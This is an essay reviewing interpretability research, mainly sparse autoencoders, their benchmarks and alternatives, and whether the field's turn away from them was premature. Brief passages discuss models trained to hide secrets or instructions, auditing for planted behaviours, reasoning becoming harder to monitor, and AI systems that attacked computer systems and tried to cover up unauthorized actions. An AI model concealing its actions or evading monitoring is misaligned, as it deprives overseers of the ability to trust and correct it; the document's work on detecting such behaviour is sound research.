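An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about the instructions a chatbot had received, and others were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review was positive. In a third group, the oracle had to predict the tokens just before or after the ones the activations came from.

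A researcher who has a suspicion but no labels can put the suspicion to an oracle as a question. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. One group of models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On a second task, finding a hidden instruction, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier internals-based method scored 52%. The third task was to infer which gender the model attributed to the user. The oracle again beat the best earlier internals-based method, which used SAEs. However, on one of the three tasks, the oracle did worse than a method that needs no access to internals, which is to have the model continue a sentence such as "The secret is".

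The question can also lead the oracle to a wrong answer. If someone asks whether the model represents the user as Russian, the oracle's answer may be based only on the question. An unprompted mention of Russian in an NLA's output is stronger evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could change their own oracles' scores by about 10 points. Asking the same question in several ways, and asking about properties known to be absent, would help to expose answers that are only guesses.

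It is also hard to tell what information an oracle's answer is based on. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that the oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that, as any language model could if given the text. A fair baseline is therefore a language model that is given the text but not the activations. The secret-word test partly avoids the problem because the word never appears in the text.

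## Whether the learned atoms match what the model uses

An atom can suggest a good hypothesis without matching anything the model uses. But the safety argument in *Toy Models* requires the atoms to match the model's features and to cover all of them.

### Recovery, consistency and canonical units

A dictionary has recovered a feature if one of its atoms points in nearly the same direction as the feature, for example with a cosine above 0.8. Researchers can measure recovery only on artificial data, where they chose the features themselves.

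On a real model, researchers can measure seed consistency instead. They train two dictionaries that differ only in their random starting values, pair the atoms one to one to maximise their total cosine similarity, and average the cosines of the pairs. As with the restarts of Arora and colleagues, agreement is encouraging, but both dictionaries can be wrong in the same way. If the training objective favours an atom that mixes commas with punctuation in general, every run may learn that atom.

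Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) considered the more demanding standard of canonical units in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. These units form a unique and complete list, and none of them breaks down into smaller units.

A low reconstruction error guarantees none of this. Take a vector of length 1 in 100 dimensions and a dictionary of 3,200 directions chosen at random. By chance, the 20 atoms closest to the vector have a cosine with it of about 0.28. The rest of each atom points in an unrelated direction, and these parts largely cancel when the atoms are added together. If K atoms each have cosine c with the vector, their sum, suitably scaled, explains a share of its squared length of about

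Kc² / (Kc² + 1 − c²)

With K = 20 and c = 0.28, a dictionary unrelated to the data can explain 63% of it because there are so many atoms to choose from.

Trained dictionaries can also reconstruct activations well without being reproducible. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on different numbers of activations from Gemma 2 2B and compared each with one trained on 500 million. The SAE trained on 50 million reconstructed nearly as well, but only 29% of its atoms had a close match in the 500-million SAE. The one trained on 5 million was modestly worse at reconstruction, and 2% of its atoms had a close match.

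Better reconstruction can make atoms less dependable. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested whether atoms stay active when a text is paraphrased. In TopK SAEs for GPT-2, raising k from 32 to 128 reduced the reconstruction error but also lowered the average chance that a rare atom survived a paraphrase, from 64.5% to 49.7%. Rare atoms often barely make the top k, so a small change in their scores can drop them. Some of these losses are correct, since an atom for a particular word should switch off when the paraphrase replaces that word.

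### Known defects

Absorption, the problem in the example of commas and punctuation, also occurs in real dictionaries. *A is for Absorption* (2024) measures it using the first letter of a word. An atom for "lion", for example, may stop the atom for an initial L from activating on that word. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, absorption was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries.

The same tests showed splitting, in which several atoms divide up one concept. Two atoms detected an initial N about as well as one did, but they detected an initial L much better than one did.

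Large dictionaries also contain atoms that combine concepts. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the atoms of the first. It often expressed an atom as a combination of atoms from a smaller dictionary, much as d₃ in the two-dimensional example is 0.6d₁ + 0.8d₂. The researchers also found that dictionaries were incomplete. They suggest either looking for canonical units by other means or choosing a dictionary size that suits the task.

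Every dictionary also leaves part of the activation unexplained. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), an SAE with 32 times as many atoms as dimensions missed 15% of the variance in Gemma 2 2B's activations. The unexplained part contains useful information, since Anthropic's classifier for harmful biology prompts did about as well on it as on the atoms.

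Paulo and Belrose found in 2025 that SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds shared only about 30% of their atoms, according to Chanin (2026) in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*. This may be less serious than it sounds, because Ghosh and colleagues cite later evidence that the unstable atoms contribute little to reconstruction and fall in the same low-dimensional subspaces from run to run. The runs may differ only in which axes they learn within a shared subspace.

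Training can also get stuck. *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) describes a case with two features and two atoms, only one of which may be active at a time. Suppose the features are at right angles and equally common, and the encoder scores the first atom higher for both. The second atom is then never active, so training never changes it. The first atom settles halfway between the features, and the reconstruction loses half of each feature's squared length. Training can't reach the better solution by small adjustments.

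Tang and colleagues call this absorption too, but the cause is different. In the comma case, the wrong atom has a lower L1 penalty, so even perfect training would produce it. A better training method could fix the two-feature case without fixing the comma case.

Finally, atoms can be interpretable even when the model has learned nothing. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap and colleagues (2025) got good automated interpretability scores for atoms from models whose weights were still random. The activations of such a model still depend on which tokens it reads, so an atom can respond to a recognizable group of words. A good description of an atom may therefore describe the text rather than anything the model has learned.

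### A test with 3,200 known features

Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 features with random directions, about 20 of which were active in each vector. They set up the SAEs to match, with 3,200 atoms and a target of 20 active per vector.

When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had an atom with a cosine similarity above 0.8. These SAEs still explained about 67% of the variance, only slightly more than the 63% explained by random atoms.

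In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in one vector in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the rarest half for less than 1%. An SAE can therefore ignore rare features and reconstruct the vectors almost as well, although these features could include the ones a safety researcher most wants to find.

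The features in this test occurred independently, which is unlikely in a real model. Korznikov and colleagues also used SynthSAEBench, an artificial dataset with correlated features arranged in hierarchies. The average cosine similarity there between a feature and its closest atom was 0.64 to 0.83 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.50 for the others, though every SAE explained at least 77% of the variance.

### Partly random dictionaries

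For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which one part stays random:

- With a frozen decoder, the atoms are random and never change, but the encoder is trained as usual.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the atoms can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
- With a frozen encoder, training can change the atoms and the activation thresholds, but not the random directions that the encoder responds to.

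The best of these scored close to the fully trained SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing with a single atom, and 0.73 against 0.72 on an editing test called RAVEL. In that test, the researcher tries to change one fact in the model's output, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

These scores come from different baselines, and none of the baselines kept up on everything. The results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B were:

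| Version | Variance explained | Probing, one atom | Probing, five atoms | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Across two models and three layers, the fully trained SAEs did significantly better than the baselines in 41 of 60 comparisons on one-atom probing and editing, so the claim that the baselines match them is too strong.

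The baselines are also less random than they sound. A soft-frozen atom can be 0.8 times its random direction plus 0.6 times any direction at right angles to it. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a cosine of 0.6 between an atom and a feature reflects substantial learning.

Freezing the decoder is a weak control for a different reason. Interpretability and probing scores depend on when an atom is active, and the encoder determines that. The frozen encoder is a fairer control for these two tests, and it did worse. Only about 30% of its atoms scored above 0.7 for interpretability.

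### What the benchmarks can measure

Even with these reservations, the results count against the tests at least as much as against SAEs. If a partly random dictionary scores nearly as well as a trained one, a high score is weak evidence that atoms match features. The similar scores aren't evidence that the trained atoms fail to match, though, because the trained dictionary could contain many true features that don't raise its score. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs.

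On Llama 3 8B, the editing test could hardly have shown a large difference between a good dictionary and a useless one. The test's score is the average of success at changing the chosen fact and success at preserving the others, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. One of the frozen-decoder baselines explained none of the variance, and its probing accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing. It still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE.

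Chanin examined the tests in SAEBench more systematically. He ran each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds and calculated the smallest difference that a single comparison can reliably detect, which was 0.016 for automated interpretability and 0.035 for one-atom probing. By this standard, the 0.03 gap in interpretability between the trained and partly random SAEs is real, but the 0.03 gap in probing is too small to detect reliably in a single comparison.

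Chanin also trained 35 SAEs on artificial data and compared their scores with how well they had recovered the features. Two tests did badly:

- Spurious correlation removal, which builds on SHIFT, measures how much of a classifier's bias disappears when researchers remove the atoms linked to it. Chanin constructed a perfect dictionary with the true features and exact codes, and 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher.
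- Targeted probe perturbation checks whether removing the atoms for one class, such as a profession, damages only the classifier for that class. In its standard form, its scores had almost no correlation with recovery of the features.

Chanin also tried removing 500 atoms at a time on Gemma 2 2B. Scores on both tests fell as training went on, so an untrained SAE scored higher than a trained one.

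Probing accuracy tracked recovery better. With one atom, its rank correlation with recovery was 0.70. With 16 atoms, accuracy was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, even though the average cosine similarity between atoms and features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Accuracy therefore no longer distinguished good dictionaries from mediocre ones. The version based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets was the most reliable test.

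The tests were least informative for comparing SAEs with small design differences, which is the comparison researchers make most often. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, using three seeds for each. Of 34 measures, only seven differed between the settings by clearly more than chance would explain, and four of those measured reconstruction. SAE designs improve mostly through small changes like this one, so researchers may have kept some changes that did nothing and rejected others that helped.

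### Going back to a separate search for each code

Some of the defects may come from the encoder, which has to choose atoms in a single pass. O'Neill and Klindt tested this on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three active at a time. When each method had to learn both the dictionary and the codes, sparse coding's codes matched the true codes over 10% better than an SAE's did. The advantage was largest where compressed sensing theory implies recovery is possible.

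They also examined the concern that stronger encoders would make the atoms harder to interpret. On GPT-2, replacing the usual encoder with a larger network reduced the reconstruction error from 0.062 to 0.051, with about 40 active atoms in both cases. The atoms were about as easy to interpret as before. Interpretability scores can't show whether a stronger method finds structure the model cannot access, which was Bricken and colleagues' other worry.

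*DB-KSVD* (2025) presents the Stanford AI Lab group's fast version of K-SVD, which also searches for each code. It ties with SAEs on SAEBench. Chanin's results suggest that this may be because the tests are too noisy to show which is better, though both methods could also be near a theoretical limit.

Choi and colleagues went further in October 2026 with a method they call ConSDL, for Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning. It has no encoder. Each training step works as follows:

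1. Find the code for each activation with 30 rounds of FISTA, using an L1 penalty and allowing no negative coefficients.
2. Keep the atoms this selects, drop the penalty and refit their coefficients, which corrects the shrinkage.
3. Look for pairs of atoms that are active on the same activation and point in very similar directions.
4. Hold the codes fixed and adjust the atoms to reduce the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the similar pairs. Then rescale each atom to length 1.

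Choi and colleagues tested ConSDL on artificial data in 768 dimensions. They varied the number of features, from 3,072 to 12,288, and the imbalance between common and rare ones, with four settings of each and about 60 features active at a time. ConSDL recovered the features and the codes almost perfectly in all 16 combinations. The SAEs generally did well when there were fewer, more evenly distributed features, and much worse with the most features and the greatest imbalance.

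The better codes have to be available during dictionary training, because recomputing them afterward does not help when the dictionary is wrong. Choi and colleagues kept trained SAE dictionaries fixed and recomputed the codes with FISTA. For a TopK SAE with 3,072 atoms and a nearly correct dictionary, the average correlation with the true coefficients rose from 0.86 to 0.95. For one with 12,288 atoms and a wrong dictionary, it stayed at 0.02.

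### Why TopK succeeds in one test and fails in another

When the features were equally common, TopK recovered nearly all of them in Korznikov and colleagues' test, but it succeeded only in the smallest of Choi and colleagues' set-ups and failed in the largest.

| | Korznikov and colleagues | Choi and colleagues, smallest | Choi and colleagues, largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 100 | 768 | 768 |
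| Features (N) | 3,200 | 3,072 | 12,288 |
| Active at a time (K) | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| K ln(N/K) | 102 | 236 | 319 |
| Variance that random atoms could explain | 63% | 32% | 40% |
| Result for TopK | 99.9% of features recovered | average cosine 0.98 | average cosine 0.18 |

The two papers calculate their scores slightly differently. Korznikov and colleagues matched each feature to its closest atom, while Choi and colleagues matched atoms and features one to one. This difference can't explain a drop from 0.98 to 0.18, which is barely above the roughly 0.14 that random atoms would get.

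A lack of information doesn't explain the failure either. The compressed sensing result that Elhage and colleagues adapted requires a number of dimensions at least proportional to K ln(N/K). Korznikov and colleagues' set-up has about one dimension per unit of this quantity, and Choi and colleagues' largest has 2.4, which makes it the easier problem by this measure. Yet TopK succeeded on the first and failed on the second, which ConSDL solved with the same data.

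The SAE more likely failed because it had too little training. It explained 40% of the variance, the same as random atoms could, so it had apparently learned almost nothing about the features' directions. Choi and colleagues trained on a million vectors regardless of the number of features, so each feature appeared in about 19,500 vectors in the smallest set-up but only 4,900 in the largest. When they made some of the 12,288 features much more common than others, TopK's average cosine rose to 0.36, which is consistent with it needing more examples of each feature. Longer training might have fixed the problem, and training on ten million vectors would test this.

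The result of an artificial test depends on the number of features, their frequencies and probably the amount of training, so a single test is poor evidence about a type of SAE. It's unclear which set-up most resembles a language model. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to the simplicity of their artificial data, since partly random TopK SAEs remained competitive on real activations. But that argument relies on the tests they had just shown to be inadequate.

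### Consistency on real models

Choi and colleagues then trained ConSDL and six kinds of SAE on two vision models and two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, using three dictionary sizes, three levels of sparsity and three seeds. Matched atoms from different ConSDL runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.84, and their coefficients had an average correlation of 0.78. These figures are 17.6% and 35.9% higher than the averages for the six SAEs. Compared with the best SAE on each measure, ConSDL improved the similarity of the atoms by only 1.9%, but the correlation of the coefficients by 13.3%.

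On the artificial data, methods whose runs agreed more closely had also recovered more of the truth, with correlations of 0.90 for atoms and 0.99 for coefficients. This makes consistency a reasonable substitute where nobody knows the features, but it can mislead when a dictionary repeats itself. The separate steps of ConSDL show how, here on Pythia-160M with 12,288 atoms:

| Version | Consistency of atoms | Atoms never active | Near-duplicate atoms |
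|---|---|---|---|
| FISTA only | 0.29 | 9,767 | 2,144 |
| With refitting | 0.84 | 0 | 3,191 |
| With refitting and the penalty on similar pairs | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |

Refitting produced most of the gain, and searching for each code separately was not enough by itself. The most consistent version had thousands of redundant atoms.

Choi and colleagues have not shown that more consistent atoms are more useful. When they trained probes on one or five atoms, ConSDL performed about as well as the SAEs. For the language models, they used the same 113 datasets as Kantamneni and colleagues. With five atoms on Pythia-160M, ConSDL's AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.80 for the best SAEs. They compared ConSDL only with other dictionaries, not with the dense probes that beat SAEs in 2025, and they did not test steering or detection on unfamiliar kinds of data.

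They also did not test a model with more than 162 million parameters. Training the largest dictionary for Pythia-160M took about ten times as long per token as training a TopK SAE. At that speed, training on 8 billion activations, the number Bricken and colleagues used, would take about a day on one data-centre graphics card. That is feasible, but the amount of computation grows with the size of both the dictionary and the activations. Scale could also make recovery worse. Pacela and colleagues tried a similar method without an encoder earlier in 2026, and its recovery declined as the dictionary grew.

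Absorption may also persist, because an exact search with an L1 penalty still favours the atom that mixes commas with punctuation. ConSDL's penalty on similar atoms would not prevent this, since it applies only to atoms that are active together, and the general punctuation atom is off when the comma atom is on.

ConSDL's atoms depend on the chosen dictionary size, so they aren't canonical units either, although runs of the same size agree with one another. In a small dictionary for the vision model CLIP, one atom responds to golden retrievers. In a dictionary four times as large, six atoms correspond to that one, for details such as fur, tails and puppies.

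Choi and colleagues did not test whether removing atoms changes the models' outputs, so they have not shown that the models use those atoms. Two runs could produce the same atoms because both found the same patterns in the text or images, even if the model does not use those patterns. An easy check would be to train ConSDL on a transformer with random weights. If the atoms were just as consistent there, consistency would not be evidence of anything the model had learned.

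## What would make the negative verdict premature

People who say that SAEs failed may mean that current SAEs lost to simpler methods on the tasks researchers tried, that SAEs will never change interpretability much, or that researchers should now work on something else. Smith and colleagues reported the losses and moved to other work, but did not commit themselves to the prediction that SAEs will never change the field much. They found it "extremely hard to distinguish between fundamental issues and fixable issues", so they made no confident claim about which flaws future SAEs would keep.

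Prematurity means something different in each case:

- The result is premature if a fairer comparison, which someone could have run at the time, would have reversed it.
- The forecast is premature if the losses were nearly as likely to happen even if SAEs were going to succeed later.
- The advice is premature if another year of a team's work on SAEs was worth more than a year on its best alternative, given what the team knew.

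The negative result holds up fairly well. The strongest evidence against it comes from steering, where Arad and colleagues moved SAEs from far below fine-tuning to near it just by choosing atoms differently. Prompting still did better than SAEs, so the original comparison exaggerated the gap but ranked the two correctly.

The advice to work on something else can be right even if nobody has shown that dictionaries will fail. Suppose there is a 20% chance that dictionaries could transform interpretability. Many groups already work on them, so if it is possible, another team-year raises the chance that somebody works out how by only 2 percentage points. That year adds 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points to the overall chance of success. Suppose another line of research would be worth half as much if it succeeded, but few people work on it, so a team-year raises its chance of success by 3 points. That year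 is worth as much as adding 1.5 points to the chance that dictionaries succeed, so the team should switch.

The calculation changes as people leave dictionary research. If so few remained that a team-year on dictionaries added 10 points, that team-year would be worth 2, and the next team should stay. Advice that was good for one team in March 2025 was therefore not necessarily good for every team. Google DeepMind reasoned similarly in December 2025, writing that researchers could have far more impact by studying models that reason at length than by studying SAEs, because fewer people had studied those models.

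### How far four losses should change an opinion

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that SAEs will or won't turn out to be transformative. Even a transformative method can lose an early test, because the task may not suit it or the current version may be poor. Let the probability of a loss be 0.6 if SAEs are transformative and 0.9 if they are not. After four independent losses, the probability that they are transformative is

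0.6⁴ / (0.6⁴ + 0.9⁴) = 0.1296 / (0.1296 + 0.6561) ≈ 0.16

If the four tests were so alike that one loss guaranteed the other three, the four losses would count as one, and the probability would fall only to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.9) = 0.40.

| Assumption | Probability after four losses |
|---|---|
| Four independent tests | 0.16 |
| Four tests worth three independent ones | 0.23 |
| Four tests worth two independent ones | 0.31 |
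| Four fully dependent tests | 0.40 |
| Four independent tests, each with a 0.85 chance of a loss even if SAEs are transformative | 0.44 |

The last row gives Marks's objection that even a perfect SAE might not have beaten a dense probe. If he is right about most of the tasks, four failures are weaker evidence against SAEs than one failure on a task that a good SAE should win.

Two people who agree about the evidence can still disagree about whether the verdict was premature if they started with different expectations for SAEs. Four independent losses divide the odds that SAEs will be transformative by about five, whatever those odds were at the start. Someone who began at 90% ends at 64% and still thinks SAEs will probably be transformative, while someone who began at 5% ends at 1% and has hardly changed their mind.

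### How independent the studies were

Smith and colleagues cited three parallel studies alongside their own.

| Study | Task | Models | Authors shared with the DeepMind post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | detecting harmful intent | Gemma 2 9B | |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | 113 classification tasks | Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Rajamanoharan, Nanda |
| Wu and colleagues | detecting and steering chosen concepts | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | none |
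| Farrell and colleagues | removing biology knowledge | two Gemma models of about 2 billion parameters | Conmy |

The shared authors are the smaller concern. They may have had the same views about which baselines were fair, but they also belonged to the team that built Gemma Scope, so they had good reason to want its SAEs to work.

The studies' overlap in SAEs is a more serious problem. At least three of the four used Gemma Scope, so a flaw in its training could have caused several of the losses. This hardly affects the result about current SAEs, but it matters for the forecast, because four losses by one family of SAEs are weaker evidence about what other dictionaries could do.

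However, the failures had different causes, including information missing from the rebuilt activations and misleading descriptions of atoms. The Llama tests also used a different set of SAEs, and the later disappointing results on test awareness and the auditing game came from still other models. It seems reasonable to count the original four as two or three independent tests, which in the example gives a probability between 0.23 and 0.31.

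A full calculation would also include the successes. If a success like HypotheSAEs is twice as likely when SAEs are transformative, it raises the probability that they are from 0.23 to 0.37. It may deserve less weight, since it involved text embeddings rather than a language model's internal activations. Members of DeepMind's team disagreed about how much weight to give the harmful-intent experiment, according to Nanda's exchange with Marks.

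### Who thought the field had overreacted, and who was not surprised

In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the interpretability researcher Garriga-Alonso (writing as agarriga) calls the reaction against SAEs an overcorrection. People had begun to tell him that SAEs don't work, implying that he should work on something else. SAEs did not help his own research, which was on recurrent networks small enough to analyse by hand. But he considers them the best attempt so far at finding a language model's concepts, and thinks that finding those concepts is the only way to understand the model fully.

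He also argues that a dictionary can be useful without being complete. When researchers trace a computation through atoms, they can include the part of the activation that the SAE failed to rebuild as an "error" node. If that node does not matter for the behaviour, the atoms have captured what was relevant, and if it matters a great deal, the researchers at least know that their explanation is missing something.

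Garriga-Alonso's ideas for improvement include using earlier tokens to help choose the atoms for the current one, and training that choice with reinforcement learning. He also suggests that features may not be directions. In one alternative theory, they are points lying between a set of archetypes. These ideas are good reasons to doubt the forecast, because the poor results of 2024 designs are weak evidence about designs that work differently. They are weaker reasons to reject the advice, because a researcher who wants to monitor or debug a model may not need a full account of its concepts, and Garriga-Alonso doesn't estimate how likely his ideas are to work.

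Others had doubted SAEs long before March 2025. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) pointed out that inserting one of the best SAEs into a language model usually left it no better than a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Most papers reported the increase in loss on a linear scale, which hid this. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because the last improvements in loss take the most compute. An SAE might capture only 10% of a model's features and still raise the loss by only a small fraction of a unit.

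Nanda replied that this seemed true, although loss is difficult to convert into compute. He thought researchers did not know how to judge an SAE's quality, and guessed that SAEs could be useful despite such errors. So the two agreed in 2024 that reconstruction was poor. The harmful-intent test was informative for Nanda because it addressed the question he had left open.

A commenter on Google DeepMind's December 2025 post had been sceptical even longer, and had therefore left interpretability out of a list of unsolved problems in machine learning safety. He called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". Being right early is some evidence of good judgment but adds no separate evidence about SAEs. Bushnaq's argument is stronger because Bushnaq identified a specific fault that others could measure.

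Marks also had little to revise, in his case because he had always treated SAEs as an elaborate form of clustering, loosely connected to the model's mechanisms.

### Decomposing weights

Sharkey's group left SAEs for theoretical reasons before DeepMind published its results. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, January 2025) lists several objections, including that SAEs reconstruct activations poorly and lack canonical units, that sparsity may stop being a good guide to interpretability when pushed far enough, and that dictionaries do not explain why some features lie close together. Even a good list of directions would not show how the network computes one activation from another.

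The group's method instead splits the network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. It trains the components so that each is as simple as possible and each input needs as few of them as possible. The 2025 version recovered the known mechanisms in three toy networks.

A later version appeared in Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, after the group had moved to the interpretability company Goodfire. It writes each weight matrix W as

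W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where each term responds to one direction in its input, v, and writes to one direction in its output, u. A second network predicts which terms matter for each token. Training then lets an adversary weaken or remove any combination of the other terms, and penalises the decomposition if the model's output changes.

This is meant to prevent splitting. Suppose the method divided one general term into 50 narrow ones and marked only one as necessary for each input. The adversary could leave many of the other 49 switched on, which would make the output too large and point it in the wrong direction. In practice, the number of terms in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 while the number available rose eightfold. With transcoders, the number in use grew roughly in proportion to the number available.

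The group decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and found that about 205 terms mattered for each token. For a given number of active elements, the method damaged the model's predictions less than transcoders trained in the usual way, but this advantage disappeared when all the methods were trained and tested on the same objectives. The terms that the method marks as unnecessary are also not always safe to remove. An adversarial search for a harmful combination of removals changed the model's predictions by a KL divergence (a measure of how much two sets of predictions differ) of 0.83 after 20 steps and 40 after 320 steps.

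*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) presents a version that needs less compute because it looks only for the mechanisms a model uses on a chosen set of data. So far, researchers have applied the full method only to models too small to do a task such as recognising harmful intent behind a jailbreak, so weight decomposition has not yet faced the kind of test that SAEs failed. The group's reasons support the forecast, but its results do not yet show that researchers who followed it made a better choice.

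### Reading neurons directly

Others at Goodfire question whether a dictionary was ever needed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers, himself included, misread the early evidence for superposition in image networks. In his view, a neuron that seems to detect unrelated things has usually developed in small steps. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

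When Bricken and colleagues rated the neurons of their one-layer model for interpretability in 2023, the median score was 0 out of 14. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job at a given end of their range (positive or negative), though the figure depends on how broadly one defines a job. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues report in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026) that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a newer Qwen model raised its loss by only 2.9%. A judge with a written description of a neuron could predict with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate it. But the comparison passages were random text, so even a vague description might have been enough.

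*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons add to the model's output instead of what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

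If these findings hold up, dictionaries might be unnecessary even if better training could fix them, and the forecast could come true for a reason the 2025 tests did not consider. Readable neurons would make a natural baseline, but they would not replace dictionaries everywhere. The probes in the harmful-intent test, for example, used the residual stream, which has no neurons of its own.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

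Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining networks by decomposing them into interpretable components. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

The reasons the verdict might be premature have more to do with urgency than with SAEs. Newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading that reasoning may catch fewer problems. Anthropic found this with Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions, and people need to find out why.

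A team that needs results within 18 months should discount a method that may take five years, even if it would eventually be excellent. The announcement therefore supports the advice for teams in Anthropic's position. It shouldn't count as a fifth loss in the calculation about the forecast, although the team's difficulty in reaching a complete explanation is some evidence against the most ambitious hopes. Der and colleagues published their turn-averaged version through Anthropic's fellows programme in June 2026, so not everyone there has stopped improving SAEs.

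### Tests that would decide

Google DeepMind set no threshold for returning to SAE research, so this section proposes four tests with thresholds. DeepMind does offer a useful rule for choosing a test, which is to ask whether success would make you believe you had made progress on the real goal. The thresholds proposed here are open to argument, but both sides should agree on the tests and thresholds before anyone sees the results.

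| Test | Baselines | Budget | Evidence for dictionaries | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind discovery of planted behaviours | the same auditor with only a chat window; the same auditor with a natural language autoencoder | equal spending per audit, including a share of each tool's training cost | at least 20 points more behaviours found than by chat alone, and as many as with the text tool | no gain over chat, or the text tool finds everything the dictionary does and more |
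| Twenty tasks fixed before training | dense probe; sparse probe on neurons; prompted model | equal labels, computing and staff time | wins on at least 15 tasks | wins on 10 or fewer |
| Consistent dictionaries on the failed tasks | the original SAEs; dense probe | the same activations and number of active atoms for each dictionary | scores rise with consistency and approach the dense probe's | consistency rises but scores do not |
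| Equal total cost | the cheapest method with the same accuracy | all spending over the model's period of use | lower total cost for a realistic number of questions | the model goes out of use before the dictionary pays for itself |

**Blind discovery.** The auditing game provides a format for this test, but it involved one model with one hidden objective. A stronger version would use 100 altered models, each with a different behaviour, and 20 unaltered ones to measure false alarms. The developers would write down each behaviour in advance, and the auditors would have no access to the training data. With 100 models, a rise in the success rate from 30% to 50% would be about three standard errors, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

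The dictionary should also train on the altered model's activations, because the text tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested began as a copy of that model. Google DeepMind regards auditing games as a good use of SAE research but warns that artificial models can have quirks that do not carry over to real ones. The set should therefore include accidental behaviours whose cause the developers later found, such as Claude Opus 4.6 answering some English prompts in Russian.

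Several earlier comparisons, including *AxBench*, chose concepts after the dictionary was trained, which could help or hurt its results. An outside group should instead choose the tasks, baselines and scoring rules before anyone trains a dictionary, and keep the test data secret.

At least half of the tasks should be ones on which supporters of SAEs expect SAEs to win, such as those where a person reads the atoms and removes the ones a classifier shouldn't use. If the tasks were independent, a method that was no better than the baselines, with an even chance of winning each task, would win 15 or more of 20 only about 2% of the time. Supporters and critics should also write down in advance how likely each result is under their own view, so that nobody can adjust the probabilities afterwards to protect an opinion. These probabilities would replace the invented 0.6 and 0.9 in the example.

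**Consistent dictionaries.** Repeating the harmful-intent experiment with more consistent dictionaries would help to separate fixable faults from fundamental ones. Researchers could train ConSDL or a similar method on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, along with ordinary SAEs of different quality. They would need a harder set of unfamiliar prompts, because the dense probe's score on the old one was nearly perfect. The most informative measure would be how much a probe's score drops when it uses reconstructed activations. If that drop shrank steadily as the dictionaries became more consistent, the 2025 result would look like a fault of the SAEs of the time.

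The experiment looks feasible on one graphics card. The estimate for Pythia-160M is one day per run. Gemma's activation vectors are 4.7 times as long, and a dictionary of 16,384 atoms would be a third larger. If the time grows in proportion to both, a run on Gemma would take about six days, plus the time needed to compute the activations. Three runs from different random starts would be enough for a first measure of consistency.

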